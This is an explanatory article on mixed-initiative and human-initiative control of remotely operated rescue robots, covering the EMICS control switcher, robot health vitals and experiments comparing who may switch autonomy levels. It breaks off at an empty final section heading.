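# Mixed-initiative control of remotely operated robots, and what happens when the operator and the AI disagree

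## What do human-initiative and mixed-initiative control mean?

A remotely operated robot is a machine that a person controls from somewhere else, usually by watching a video feed and moving a joystick. Many of these robots also have software that can drive them without help. In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the software can take over the driving during a job. In human-initiative control, only the person can. Much of the research concerns ground robots that search collapsed buildings or inspect damaged nuclear plants, where neither the person nor the software drives reliably alone.

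### Why both the operator and the software fail

After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, rescuers sent robots under the rubble, into voids that people and search dogs could not enter. Ten years later, robots went into the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, where the radiation was dangerous to people. Distance protects the operator but takes away most of what a driver normally relies on. According to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), the World Trade Center operators made driving mistakes because they were exhausted, short of sleep, and could see little through dust and poor light. At Fukushima, plant workers with only brief training drove the robots for hours at a time, wearing hazmat suits, while radiation alarms went off. Rescue operators also have to tell their teammates what the robot has found, which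 distracts them from driving.

The software has trouble in the same places. These robots typically find their way by comparing laser range readings with a map. In one experiment by Chiou and colleagues in a university building, shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams and corrupted the readings. A box that was missing from the map narrowed an office doorway so much that the robot crept forward or got stuck. A weak WiFi signal in one office delayed both the operator's commands and the returning video. Disaster sites can be much worse. Jiang and Arkin note in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* that radiation also threatens robots whose electronics lack special hardening, and that the only robot lost at the World Trade Center was a wireless one.

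The Fukushima robots had some autonomous capabilities, but the responders did not trust them and drove the robots manually. Chiou and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people still did most of the driving in such work, partly because high-risk industries distrusted autonomy and partly because a half-collapsed building keeps changing and somebody has to judge whether a victim is alive. They argued for combining human and software control because people and software tend to fail at different times. For example, an operator busy with a radio call could let the robot drive itself down a corridor, then take over when the laser readings become unreliable.

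### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy (LOA) is how much of its behaviour its own software decides. Levels range from teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot from a distance, for example with a joystick, to full autonomy, in which the software controls everything.

The usual reference for the idea is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people and computers might divide the work of controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the highest, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the person afterwards.

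Experiments with mobile robots tend to use far fewer levels. The robot that Chiou and colleagues used had two. In teleoperation, the operator drove with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator still chose the destination by clicking on a map, but the robot drove itself there.

Some people have criticized the use of a single scale, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is whether a robot can do a task unaided, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control while doing it. A robot may be able to cross an office alone but not have permission to start. Both properties also vary from task to task, so one number for the whole robot can be misleading. Disputes over who should be driving are largely about permission, and a robot's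 level on the scale does not determine who may change that level.

Variable autonomy is a design in which the level of autonomy (LOA) can change during the task. A robot does not have variable autonomy if its operator must pick a level at the start and keep it. Other researchers call much the same thing "adjustable autonomy" or "sliding autonomy".

### Who may change the level

Variable-autonomy systems differ in who has the authority to change the LOA. Only the operator has it in a human-initiative (HI) system, only the software has it in a robot-initiative (RI) system, and both have it in a mixed-initiative (MI) system. The part of the software that changes the LOA is called the control switcher.

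Chiou and colleagues built all three systems from nearly the same parts. In their HI system, the operator changed the level of autonomy with a joypad button. Their MI system kept the button and added a control switcher, EMICS, which compares the robot's progress with an ideal planner's and can also change the level. For RI control, they left the switcher running and disabled the button, which showed how well the switcher did with no help from the operator.

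The distinction depends on who has the authority to switch the robot's level of autonomy, whether or not they use it. In one experiment, the AI switcher never changed the level for 4 of the 16 participants, but those trials were still mixed-initiative because it could have done so at any moment. Software that only suggests a change and leaves the decision to the operator belongs under human-initiative control.

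### Jiang and Arkin's definition and taxonomy

Jiang and Arkin trace the phrase "mixed initiative" to a 1970 paper by Carbonell on a computer tutor that held a dialogue with students, and they date its first use in human-robot teaming to 1997. They found that roboticists had adopted the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. They define mixed-initiative interaction as a strategy in which humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative from (to) each other" during a mission. An "initiative" can be any element of the mission, from the robot's low-level motion to the choice of its goals. It is mixed only if each side has the authority to take it from the other.

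Jiang and Arkin classified sixteen systems labeled mixed-initiative, and eight failed that test because the human and the robot had no initiative in common. In one rescue system, the robot looked for victims while the operator steered, and neither could take over the other's job. In another, the operator could interrupt the robots at any time, but they could never interrupt the operator. This arrangement is close to what Chiou and colleagues call human-initiative control.

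The taxonomy covers what both sides may control, when one side takes over from the other, and how they hand over control. For example, a 2003 design by Bruemmer and colleagues for driving robots in hazardous environments had four modes, ranging from teleoperation to full autonomy.

The first dimension is the span of mixed initiative. Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, list the phases that each side may control, and count those on both lists, $|I_{human} \cap I_{robot}|$. A count of zero is "disjoint", one is "slightly-joint", two is "mostly-joint" and three is "significantly-joint". Bruemmer's design is slightly-joint, because the operator and the robot share control only of low-level navigation and obstacle avoidance, and only in the two middle modes.

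The second dimension is how the robot decides when to take or give up the initiative. A reactive system responds directly to an event, such as an obstacle in front of a sensor. A deliberative system weighs costs and benefits using a model of the operator, the task or the surroundings, which is slower but can detect a problem that no single sensor reading reveals. Jiang and Arkin class Bruemmer's design as a hybrid because the robot can react to obstacles and can also change mode when the operator seems to be driving very badly, judging by how often commands arrive and how many are dangerous.

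The third dimension is how the two sides coordinate hand-offs. They may do so explicitly, by announcing or requesting a change, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. They may also switch between these methods as conditions change, or not coordinate at all. Jiang and Arkin take hand-offs seriously partly because hospital research found that errors in handing patients from one team to another contributed to preventable deaths. Bruemmer's design uses explicit coordination. One proposal was for the robot to announce that it was taking control and give the person a chance to veto.

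Applying the categories takes some judgement. Chiou and colleagues class their robot as mostly-joint, deliberative and explicitly coordinated. They call it mostly-joint because they count two shared elements, navigation and changing the LOA. But changing the LOA is not one of Jiang and Arkin's three phases, so on a strict count the robot looks slightly-joint.

The definition also covers systems in which neither the operator nor the robot changes the level of autonomy (LOA). For example, Jiang and Arkin count a joystick that pushes back against the operator's hand when the robot detects an obstacle as mixed-initiative. Most researchers would call this shared control, because the operator and the robot both influence the motion while the LOA stays the same.

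### Traded control and shared control

In traded control, the operator and the software take turns driving the robot. In shared control, their commands are combined at the same moment. The rule for how much each side's command counts is called arbitration, and in shared control it is often a weighted average. The HI, RI and MI systems that Chiou and colleagues built all use traded control, since the robot is always in either teleoperation or autonomy.

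Researchers do not always use the terms this way. Chiou and colleagues note that "shared control" sometimes means any cooperation between a person and a robot's software, and sometimes only the mixing of their commands. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats "shared autonomy" as the newer name for shared control. Its arbitration schemes range from continuous blending to explicit switching between modes, which is traded control by another name. A paper's title is therefore a poor guide to which method its robot used. The title *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) suggests that the choice between the two methods is itself in dispute for cars.

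To see the differences, suppose a robot is heading into an office. A box that isn't on its map has narrowed the doorway, and there is a hazard sign on the wall beside the door.

- **Teleoperation:** The operator steers through the gap by eye. If the video is poor or the operator looks away, the robot hits the box or stands still, and the software does nothing about it.
- **Human-initiative control:** The robot is driving itself and stalls at the box. It stays there until the operator notices, presses the button and drives it through. An operator who is busy on the radio may take a while to notice.
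- **Robot-initiative control:** The switcher registers the stall and hands the driving to the operator. If the operator then stops to read the sign, the switcher may register another lack of progress and return the robot to autonomy, and the operator has no button with which to object.
- **Mixed-initiative control:** The switcher can hand over the stalled robot, as before. If it takes the robot back while the operator is reading the sign, the operator can press the button and reclaim it.
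- **Shared control:** The operator pushes the joystick a little too far to the left, the software's command points to the middle of the gap, and the robot follows a path between the two. Nobody takes over from anybody. An operator who turns towards the sign may feel the robot pulling back towards the door.

### Conflict for control

The mixed-initiative case could easily continue, with the switcher taking control again a few seconds later and the operator pressing the button again. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) calls this conflict for control, a repeated cycle in which the operator and the software override each other's attempts to take control of the robot and neither gives way.

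A disagreement need not become a conflict. An operator who prefers a different route may take over with one button press and meet no further interference. Some disagreements are the reason for having a second driver. If an operator has left the robot standing in teleoperation while answering a colleague, a switcher that returns it to autonomy overrides the operator's last choice but probably helps. Problems arise when the software treats a deliberate action, such as stopping to read a sign, as poor driving. Panagopoulos and colleagues relied on human judgement to identify conflicts in their experiment. The experimenters noted each conflict they believed they saw, and the participants said aloud when they felt one.

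### Measuring the operator's workload

To measure whether the software's help spares the operator effort, researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people fill in a questionnaire rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, usually between 0 and 100, with higher scores meaning more workload. The score measures how hard the work felt, which may not match how well the person drove. It works best for comparing systems that the same people have tried. Panagopoulos and colleagues made this comparison easier by letting participants revise their ratings of the first system while they rated the second.

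Driving a robot around a quiet laboratory may not demand much attention, so experimenters often give the operator a secondary task. Chiou and colleagues used ten cards, each with pictures of two three-dimensional objects. The operator had to say whether the objects were identical but rotated, as they were on half of the cards, or mirror images. In a later experiment, they used a task closer to rescue work, in which operators marked victims, hazards and the robot's path on a paper floor plan.

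Chiou and colleagues had found that people who tried to do both tasks at once either ignored the cards or guessed at random so that they could keep driving. They therefore told participants to put the secondary task first and to drive only if they could manage both. Under this rule, the robot lacks the driver's full attention at known points in every trial, so the experimenters can compare trials in which only the operator can change the level of autonomy with trials in which the software can change it too.

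## How does a robot decide to take control from its operator?

A control switcher changes the level of autonomy (LOA) when something the robot can measure, such as its speed, is poor enough. It relies on such measurements because it cannot directly observe that an operator is tired, busy or making a mistake. Chiou and colleagues built the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS), which measures the robot's progress towards its destination. The "expert" is software that calculates how fast the robot would be moving if nothing had gone wrong.

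### The ideal planner

The expert is a standard route planner from the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software. It uses the robot's position, the destination and a map of the building to calculate the shortest route and a suitable speed for the next stretch. It keeps doing this whether the operator or the software is driving.

The planner ignores any obstacle that isn't on the map. Chiou and colleagues designed it this way so that the suggested speed would be an upper limit on what any driver could achieve. As a side effect, a careful driver looks slow near an unmapped box, because the planner's route goes straight through it.

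At each update, the switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed $s_R$ from the planner's ideal speed $s_E$ to get the raw error:

$$e_t = s_E - s_R$$

Only forward and backward speed counts toward the error. The robot in these experiments could reach 0.4 m/s, but the largest possible error was 0.1 m/s, because the limits on its acceleration kept the planner's target speed within 0.1 m/s above the current speed. A robot that is standing still when it should be moving therefore has an error of 0.1 m/s. On this description, a robot moving down an open corridor at 0.1 m/s could have the same error, since the planner's target would be 0.2 m/s.

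### Smoothing the error

Robots often slow down for a moment without anything being wrong. To avoid reacting to every hesitation, EMICS uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new error with the average so far:

$$E_t = \alpha \cdot e_t + (1 - \alpha) \cdot E_{t-1}$$

The smoothing factor $\alpha$ is 0.06, so each new average is 6% the newest reading and 94% the previous average. One update at the maximum error raises the average from zero to 0.006 m/s. A reading loses half its weight after about 11 updates. A larger $\alpha$ would make the switcher react faster to real trouble, but also to harmless pauses.

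The first version of the switcher changed the level of autonomy (LOA) whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 m/s. A robot running steadily 0.05 m/s below the ideal speed would never trigger a change, because the smoothed error would never rise above 0.05 m/s. A robot running steadily 0.08 m/s below the ideal would trigger one after 34 updates.

### Fitting the trigger to earlier operators

Chiou and colleagues chose both numbers using recordings from an earlier experiment in which only the operator could change the LOA. They replayed the recordings through the switcher with many different pairs of values, a procedure called a grid search, and noted when the switcher would have acted. They then compared those times with the moments at which the operators had really switched. The cost of a pair of values for one trial was

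$$j = \sum_k |\hat{t}_k - t_k| + c \cdot p$$

where $\hat{t}_k$ is the time of a predicted switch, $t_k$ is the time of the operator's actual switch, $c$ is the number of predictions that were not close to any actual switch, and $p$ is the penalty for each of those. Suppose an operator switched 60 and 140 seconds into a trial, and the switcher would have acted at 63, 100 and 141 seconds. The cost would be $3 + 1 + p$, because the operator did nothing near the 100-second mark. The values with the lowest total cost across all the participants were $\alpha = 0.06$ and a threshold of 0.07 m/s.

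This method assumes that the operators were right to switch when they did, which is doubtful. In *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, Chiou (2017) analysed the behaviour of the 23 operators in that experiment with usable data. They switched 9.78 times per trial on average, but those who switched more did not finish measurably faster or slower. One operator switched 37 times, briefly taking over wherever he felt the robot was driving badly, for example around sharp corners. Chiou concluded that people also switched for reasons unrelated to performance, such as liking to be in control. Some may have switched to autonomy early because they expected the next secondary task, and a measure of how the robot has been moving cannot predict such a switch.

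When Chiou and colleagues tried the plain threshold in a pilot with a few participants, it changed the level of autonomy far too often, and they judged it too intrusive to be practical. They attributed this to oversensitivity. The replay method may have contributed, because a recording can't show how the robot's driving would change after a predicted switch or whether the operator would object.

### The three fuzzy rules

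The second version, which became EMICS, uses fuzzy logic, a method in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to another. The categories for the smoothed error are "small", "medium" and "large". For example, an error of 0.07 m/s belongs to "medium" with a strength of 0.67 and to "large" with a strength of 0.25. Chiou and colleagues used the fitted threshold to place the "large" category and set the other two by judgement so that they overlapped smoothly. The switcher applies three rules:

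1. If the error is small or medium, keep the current LOA.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the LOA.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current LOA.

The robot follows the rule whose conditions fit most strongly. The same rules apply in both directions, so a large error switches a teleoperated robot to autonomy and an autonomous robot to teleoperation.

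The reversing rule protects an operator who is backing the robot out of a corner. The planner would drive the robot forward, so the error is at its maximum while the robot reverses, even if the operator is right to reverse. Switching to autonomy halfway through could cause a collision. EMICS therefore treats reversing as a likely attempt to escape and leaves the operator in control. A backward speed of 0.03 m/s or more counts fully as reversing.

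The fuzzy categories probably made little difference. Since the switcher can only change the LOA or keep it, the categories just raise the threshold slightly when the robot isn't reversing, from 0.07 m/s to about 0.074 m/s, where "large" becomes stronger than "medium". Only the reversing rule adds new information. Neither of the two main experiments included the plain threshold version, so they do not show which change helped most. The fuzzy design is easy to extend, however. Chiou and colleagues suggest, for instance, a rule that would move the robot into shared control when the error is medium.

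When EMICS changes the level of autonomy, the operator hears an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a synthetic voice announces the new level, and a notice appears on the screen. EMICS then resets its error average and cannot act again for a couple of seconds.

### An operator stops to read a sign

Suppose an operator is driving the robot by teleoperation towards the middle of an office and stops to read a hazard sign. The planner still recommends moving, so the raw error stays at 0.1 m/s. If the smoothed error was zero when the robot stopped, then after $n$ updates it is

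$$E_n = 0.1\,(1 - 0.94^n)$$

The table shows how the fuzzy categories respond.

| Updates since the stop | Smoothed error (m/s) | Strength of "medium" | Strength of "large" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | Operator keeps control |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0 | Operator keeps control |
| 15 | 0.060 | 1 | 0 | Operator keeps control |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Operator keeps control |
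| 21 | 0.073 | 0.48 | 0.39 | Operator keeps control |
| 22 | 0.074 | 0.38 | 0.47 | Software takes control |

The plain threshold would have triggered after 20 updates, and EMICS takes over after 22. The robot then starts driving towards the middle of the room while the operator is still reading, even though nothing is wrong with either of them. The delay in seconds depends on how often the switcher updates, which Chiou and colleagues do not report. The delay would be shorter if the operator had already slowed down to look for the sign. For example, starting from a smoothed error of 0.03 m/s, the software would take over after 16 updates.

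The numbers would be the same if the operator had stopped to answer a colleague on the radio and forgotten about the robot, but in that case a takeover would be useful. Raising the threshold cannot separate the two cases. With a threshold of 0.09 m/s, the plain switcher would wait 38 updates instead of 20 before interrupting the person reading the sign, but it would also wait 38 updates before moving the forgotten robot. EMICS has a fuzzy category for zero speed, but none of its rules uses it. A rule that left every stationary robot alone would avoid interrupting someone reading a sign, but it would also prevent the robot from helping a distracted operator.

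Evidence from a different kind of robot suggests that inactivity often means the operator is struggling. *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026) measured the share of time in which operators were not activating any robot action. Both this share and the mental demand operators reported were significantly higher in the task designed to vary their workload than in the other three tasks. A pause is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show whether a particular operator is overloaded or looking at something.

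### What the design assumes

EMICS assumes that the robot has a known destination, a map of the area around it and a planner that can reliably calculate a route and speed. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the authorities could supply a floor plan, or that a drone could map the building beforehand. However, a floor plan may no longer be accurate after a collapse, and the destination can change without the software having any record of it. The operator reading the sign has, in effect, a new destination beside it, but the planner is still calculating speeds for the old one.

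The design also assumes that the operator is willing to give up and receive control, which is not true of an operator in the middle of reading a sign. In the real-robot trial, this led to the repeated takeovers that the previous section called conflict for control.

Finally, the design of EMICS assumes that whoever receives control can fix the problem. EMICS measures how badly the current driver is doing without estimating whether the other would do better. Suppose an operator is marking a floor plan while the robot stands in a corridor where shiny walls corrupt its laser readings. The error is large, so EMICS switches to autonomy, although the software may not be able to drive there either. The assumptions held well enough in the simulation trial, where the route was simple and the operators had little reason to leave it.

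### Robot vitals

A different approach is to look for signs of what is going wrong. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) borrows the idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score for how ill a patient is. The paper defines five "vitals" for a mobile robot, each giving the probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning so impaired that it is likely to perform badly or break down.

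| Vital | What raises the probability | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | The robot stops getting closer or moves away | About 0.7 when its progress is clearly unlike a normal approach |
| Vertical jolts | Rough ground shakes or tilts the robot | Close to 1 for a jolt that could tip it over |
| Localization error | Two estimates of its position drift apart, for example because the wheels are spinning on the spot | Rises by 0.2 per second and reaches 1 after 5 seconds |
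| Speed | The robot is almost stationary or exceeds its top speed | 0.5 after 2.5 seconds and about 0.9 after 4 seconds |
| Laser noise | The range readings become noisy | Low at the noise level that left navigation unharmed, and high at the level that often stopped the robot |

Ramesh and colleagues add these probabilities and scale the sum to get an overall probability $P$. They then calculate the robot's health by adding up $P \log P$ over a period of time. The best possible score is zero, and more negative scores mean worse health.

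In this formula, $P \log P$ falls until $P$ reaches about 0.37, then climbs back to zero as $P$ approaches 1. As written, the formula would give a robot that was certain to be in trouble the same score as a perfectly healthy one. A switcher that used this score would need to guard against that case.

In the experiments, though, the robot's health score did fall as the task got harder. Ramesh and colleagues first had a simulated robot drive itself across arenas with different amounts of rough ground and laser noise, with 15 trials in each condition. Without rough ground or added noise, the robot took 40 seconds on average and its average health was −0.7. With both, its average health fell to between −1.22 and −1.48. Across the trials, the correlation between health and completion time was −0.93, so the robot nearly always took longer when its health was worse.

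Ramesh and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot, a high-friction rubber mat and obstacles. They used only four vitals because the robot had no sensor for jolts. The correlation was −0.77 over three conditions of 14 trials each. The robot failed to finish five trials, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck or failed. They suggest that a switcher could call the operator when health falls below a threshold.

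These correlations are partly to be expected, because two of the vitals measure whether the robot is moving and getting closer to its goal, and a robot that scores badly on those will take longer to arrive. The vitals are more useful for telling problems apart. EMICS registers the same error whether the laser is noisy, the wheels are spinning or the operator is on the radio. Separate vitals, unlike a single combined health score, could show that the laser is the problem, which would be a reason to give control to a person watching the video.

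While the operator read the hazard sign, the robot's vitals for speed and distance would rise and the other three would stay low. The robot would probably look healthier than one spinning its wheels in rubble, but it would still look unhealthy. Ramesh and colleagues tested only robots that were driving themselves and left the use of vitals in mixed-initiative control for later work. A follow-up, *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024), adapts the idea to a rover, using four vitals that include changes in heading and motor voltage.

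### Triggers based on the connection, the terrain and the operator

The least controversial reason for a robot to take control is that the operator can no longer send commands. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) describes a robot arm that finishes a movement by itself when it detects that the connection has dropped or the delay has become too long. Chiou and colleagues regard this kind of backup as a benefit of mixed-initiative control, although they did not test it.

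Other triggers act before performance drops. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) uses estimates of where a ground robot can safely go on difficult terrain to set boundaries. If the operator's command would cross one, the robot can reject the command or stop. This could prevent a fall that EMICS would register only after the robot had stopped making progress. The paper also warns that the robot may override reasonable commands, which can damage the operator's trust and lead to more overrides.

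Several researchers have tried to measure the operator's condition directly. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was available to drive. Panagopoulos and colleagues later built a successor to EMICS that uses information about the operator's state and intentions.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) takes the same approach with emotion. Its system estimates the emotional state of an operator controlling two robot arms and uses that estimate to decide when to offer automated guidance. The researchers argue that help triggered only by the task can fail to match what the operator needs. In a study of 30 people, the guidance increased what they call the operators' "productive state" by up to 39.7%. That figure describes the operators' estimated state, which may not match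 how well they did the task.

### Comparing the two possible drivers

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes a method called Flip-Team. Unlike these triggers, it compares what would happen if the person drove with what would happen if the software drove. It assigns a penalty to poor control, such as straying from the intended path, and predicts the total future penalty under each driver. It also penalizes the switch itself, because a hand-over takes attention and can go wrong.

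Let $\Delta$ be the future cost under the software minus the future cost under the operator. A positive $\Delta$ means that the operator is the better driver. Let $h$ be the operator's cost of switching and $a$ the software's. In the simplest case, an operator who is driving should keep control as long as

$$\Delta + h + a > 0$$

For example, if each side loses 1 unit when control switches, the software should drive only if it would save at least 2 units. A brief dip in the operator's performance would not justify a switch.

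When the software is driving, the method also includes $p$, the probability that the operator's attempt to take over succeeds without the software's agreement. Banik and Hovakimyan use this number to represent how readily the person intervenes. The attempt carries the penalty $h$ whether or not it succeeds, but brings the benefit $\Delta$ only with probability $p$, so it is worthwhile when $\Delta$ is at least $h/p$. With $h = 1$, an alert operator with $p = 0.8$ should step in when the benefit is at least 1.25 units, while a tired one with $p = 0.25$ should wait until it is at least 4 units.

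Flip-Team predicts whether the other driver can fix the problem instead of assuming that it can. This requires a good model of how both sides will drive. Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on holding a four-rotor drone at the right height, where it had a lower cost than leaving either side in control throughout. A good model is much harder to obtain for a person driving a robot through a damaged building, and they have not yet fitted $p$ to the behaviour of real operators.

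Flip-Team also gives the software less power than EMICS does. While the person is driving, the software can take control only if both agree. The robot therefore could not drive away while the operator was reading a hazard sign. It also could not take over from an operator who had forgotten about the robot, because the model treats doing nothing as keeping control.

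## Does switching control during a task improve performance?

In simulated trials, people drove a robot faster when they could switch between teleoperation and autonomy than when they had to use one of them throughout. The evidence that letting the software switch also helps is weaker, and comes mainly from a trial in which the operators had already practised the same task. A later experiment that gave human-initiative and mixed-initiative operators equal practice found no difference in how well they drove.

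### When only the operator can switch

*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) tested human-initiative (HI) control in a simulated maze measuring 11 by 13.5 metres. Operators drove a wheeled robot from one end to the other and back along the only route, using only the robot's video and a map. The researchers had previously used a real robot and a real maze, but changing daylight altered the video and the battery's charge altered the robot's top speed, so they moved to a simulator to make the trials more alike.

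The maze had one area that hindered the software and another that hindered the operator. In the first, the simulator added random noise to the robot's laser readings, which made the robot worse at working out its position and avoiding obstacles. In the second, the experimenter gave the operator the set of object cards described earlier. The robot crossed both areas on the way out and on the way back. The areas did not overlap, so the software and the operator were never hindered at the same time.

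Twenty-four people each did one trial with teleoperation, one with autonomy and one with HI control, in varying order, and 23 produced usable data. Before the trials, everyone had to complete a training course in each mode within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with the noise and the cards. The autonomy trials included some manual driving, because the experimenter told the operator to free the robot with the joystick if it got stuck in a corner.

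| Average per trial | Teleoperation | Autonomy | HI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time to finish a set of cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |
| Mistakes on a set of cards | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operators finished 16 seconds (about 4%) sooner with HI control than with teleoperation, and 70 seconds (about 15%) sooner than with autonomy. They also had far fewer collisions than with teleoperation. In recordings, most of the teleoperation collisions happened during the card task, when people tried to drive and judge the cards at the same time. With HI control, they could let the software drive while they looked at the cards.

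Being able to switch did not measurably help people with the cards. They took about 40 seconds per set in all three modes, compared with about 33 seconds when they had no robot to look after. Chiou and colleagues suggest that just having the robot waiting was enough to distract them.

The size of these gains depends on how badly the experimenters hindered each driver. Chiou explains in his thesis that autonomy came last because the noise stopped the robot, while the cards often only slowed the operator. In his earlier pilot with a real robot, autonomy with heavy noise was slower than every other condition, including autonomy with light noise. The maze was also well suited to switching, because one driver could always cope when the other could not. In a real building, the laser might fail while the operator is on the radio, and switching would help much less.

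### Why operators switched

In a companion paper, *Human-initiative variable autonomy* (2016), the same group examined how people used the switch button and concluded that they also switch for reasons unrelated to performance. According to Chiou's thesis, operators spent an average of 62.7% of the HI trial in autonomy, although a minority mostly drove by hand. The share of time in autonomy had almost no relationship with completion time. Some people may have driven by hand because they distrusted the software.

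The operators' comments also point to reasons other than speed. They described HI control as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it to the other modes. Those who spent more of the trial in autonomy tended to report less workload (correlation −0.45). This does not establish that autonomy made the task easier, because people who already found it easy may have been more willing to let the software drive.

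Chiou reports a correlation of −0.43 between the number of switches and completion time, and treats it as not statistically significant. With 23 people, though, a correlation of that size would normally be significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. (A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no relationship, and researchers usually call a result significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05.) Unless the correlation is a misprint, operators who switched more tended to finish sooner. Personal preference could still explain many of their switches, but the data would no longer be evidence that frequent switching made no difference.

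### When the software can switch too

About seven months later, 16 of the participants returned to the same maze to try EMICS. Each completed one trial with mixed-initiative (MI) control and one with robot-initiative (RI) control, in varying order. Chiou and colleagues compared the results with those participants' HI trials from the first visit.

| Average per trial | HI control | MI control | RI control |
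|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time to finish a set of cards | 40 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Share of time in autonomy | 57.7% | 53% | 49.1% |

People finished about 11% sooner with MI control and 6% sooner with RI control than with HI control. They also got through the cards as quickly as when they had no robot to look after. The differences in collisions were not significant.

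At face value, these gains are much larger than HI control's 4% gain over teleoperation, but operators did every HI trial on their first visit and every MI and RI trial on their second. By the second visit, they had trained and driven through the maze once in each of the three original modes.

### How much of the gain came from practice?

Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped, but point out that RI control also beat HI control. Operators had no switch button in the RI trials, so getting better at deciding when to press it could not have helped them finish sooner.

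This rules out only one kind of learning. The operators could also have got better at steering, reading the video or judging the cards, and they may have remembered the maze. All of this would have helped in the RI trials, where they still drove by hand for about half the time. Completion times varied much less in the MI trials than in the HI trials, with a standard deviation of 15.6 seconds instead of 34.9. This may be because EMICS helped the slowest operators, but practice can also bring people's times closer together.

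Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, measured the effect of practice directly. They divided 20 people into an HI group and an MI group with similar gaming and robot-driving experience. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to pass an obstacle course before starting. They then did the same simulated rescue task five times. Each trial included 30 seconds of laser noise and 30 seconds of comparing rotated objects, at random times so that nobody could learn when to expect them.

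Both groups completed the fifth trial significantly faster than the first, and performance on the object task also improved. Performance showed no sign of levelling off by the end of the roughly 75-minute experiment. The operators in the earlier EMICS trial had probably not reached their best either, so some of their improvement between visits could have come from practice. However, the five trials took place on one day, so they do not show how much of a skill people keep after seven months.

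The HI and MI groups drove equally well. This comparison is fairer than the one in the EMICS trial because neither group had a head start. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for MI control. In the later trial with a real robot, which also varied the order of the modes, HI control beat teleoperation, but MI control did not clearly do so.

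Operators seem to need more training than most experiments provide. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* cites an earlier study in which people practised driving a teleoperated robot through a gap for an hour and were still improving at the end. Another group of researchers gave participants only 20 minutes to get to know their robot, which they admitted was too short but called realistic, because a real operator might train once and then rarely use the system. Some of their participants rejected the more autonomous modes, possibly because they had not learned to use them properly. An experiment with barely trained operators may therefore underestimate how much switching can help experts, even if it is a good guide to what would happen in an emergency.

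### Other doubts about the EMICS trial

Chiou and colleagues compared three pairs of modes without correcting for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The advantages of MI and RI over HI in completion time and workload would remain significant, since their *p*-values were below 0.01, but the difference in workload between MI and RI, with a *p*-value of 0.05, would not. Practice is therefore a more serious problem for the main results than false positives.

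Another reason for doubt is that EMICS started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average MI trial, and the operators started the rest. Still, one or two switches could save a lot of time. A set of cards took about 35 seconds, so an operator who left the robot standing in teleoperation for the whole set would lose about that long. EMICS could save most of that time by taking over promptly, but the averages do not show how often this happened.

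People finished sooner in the RI trials than with HI control, even though the RI trials averaged only 3.1 switches. This suggests that many of the operators' own switches saved little time. In both the MI and RI trials, people who spent more time in autonomy tended to have worse driving scores, which combined completion time with a 10-second penalty for each collision.

The comparison between MI and RI control is the least affected by practice, because people did both on the same visit and in varying order. MI control was 18 seconds faster. EMICS ran in both modes, and the only difference was whether the operator had a button to switch control. The trial's best-controlled result therefore supports letting the operator switch, but it provides little evidence about the value of adding EMICS to a system in which the operator can already switch.

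### Why the work felt easier

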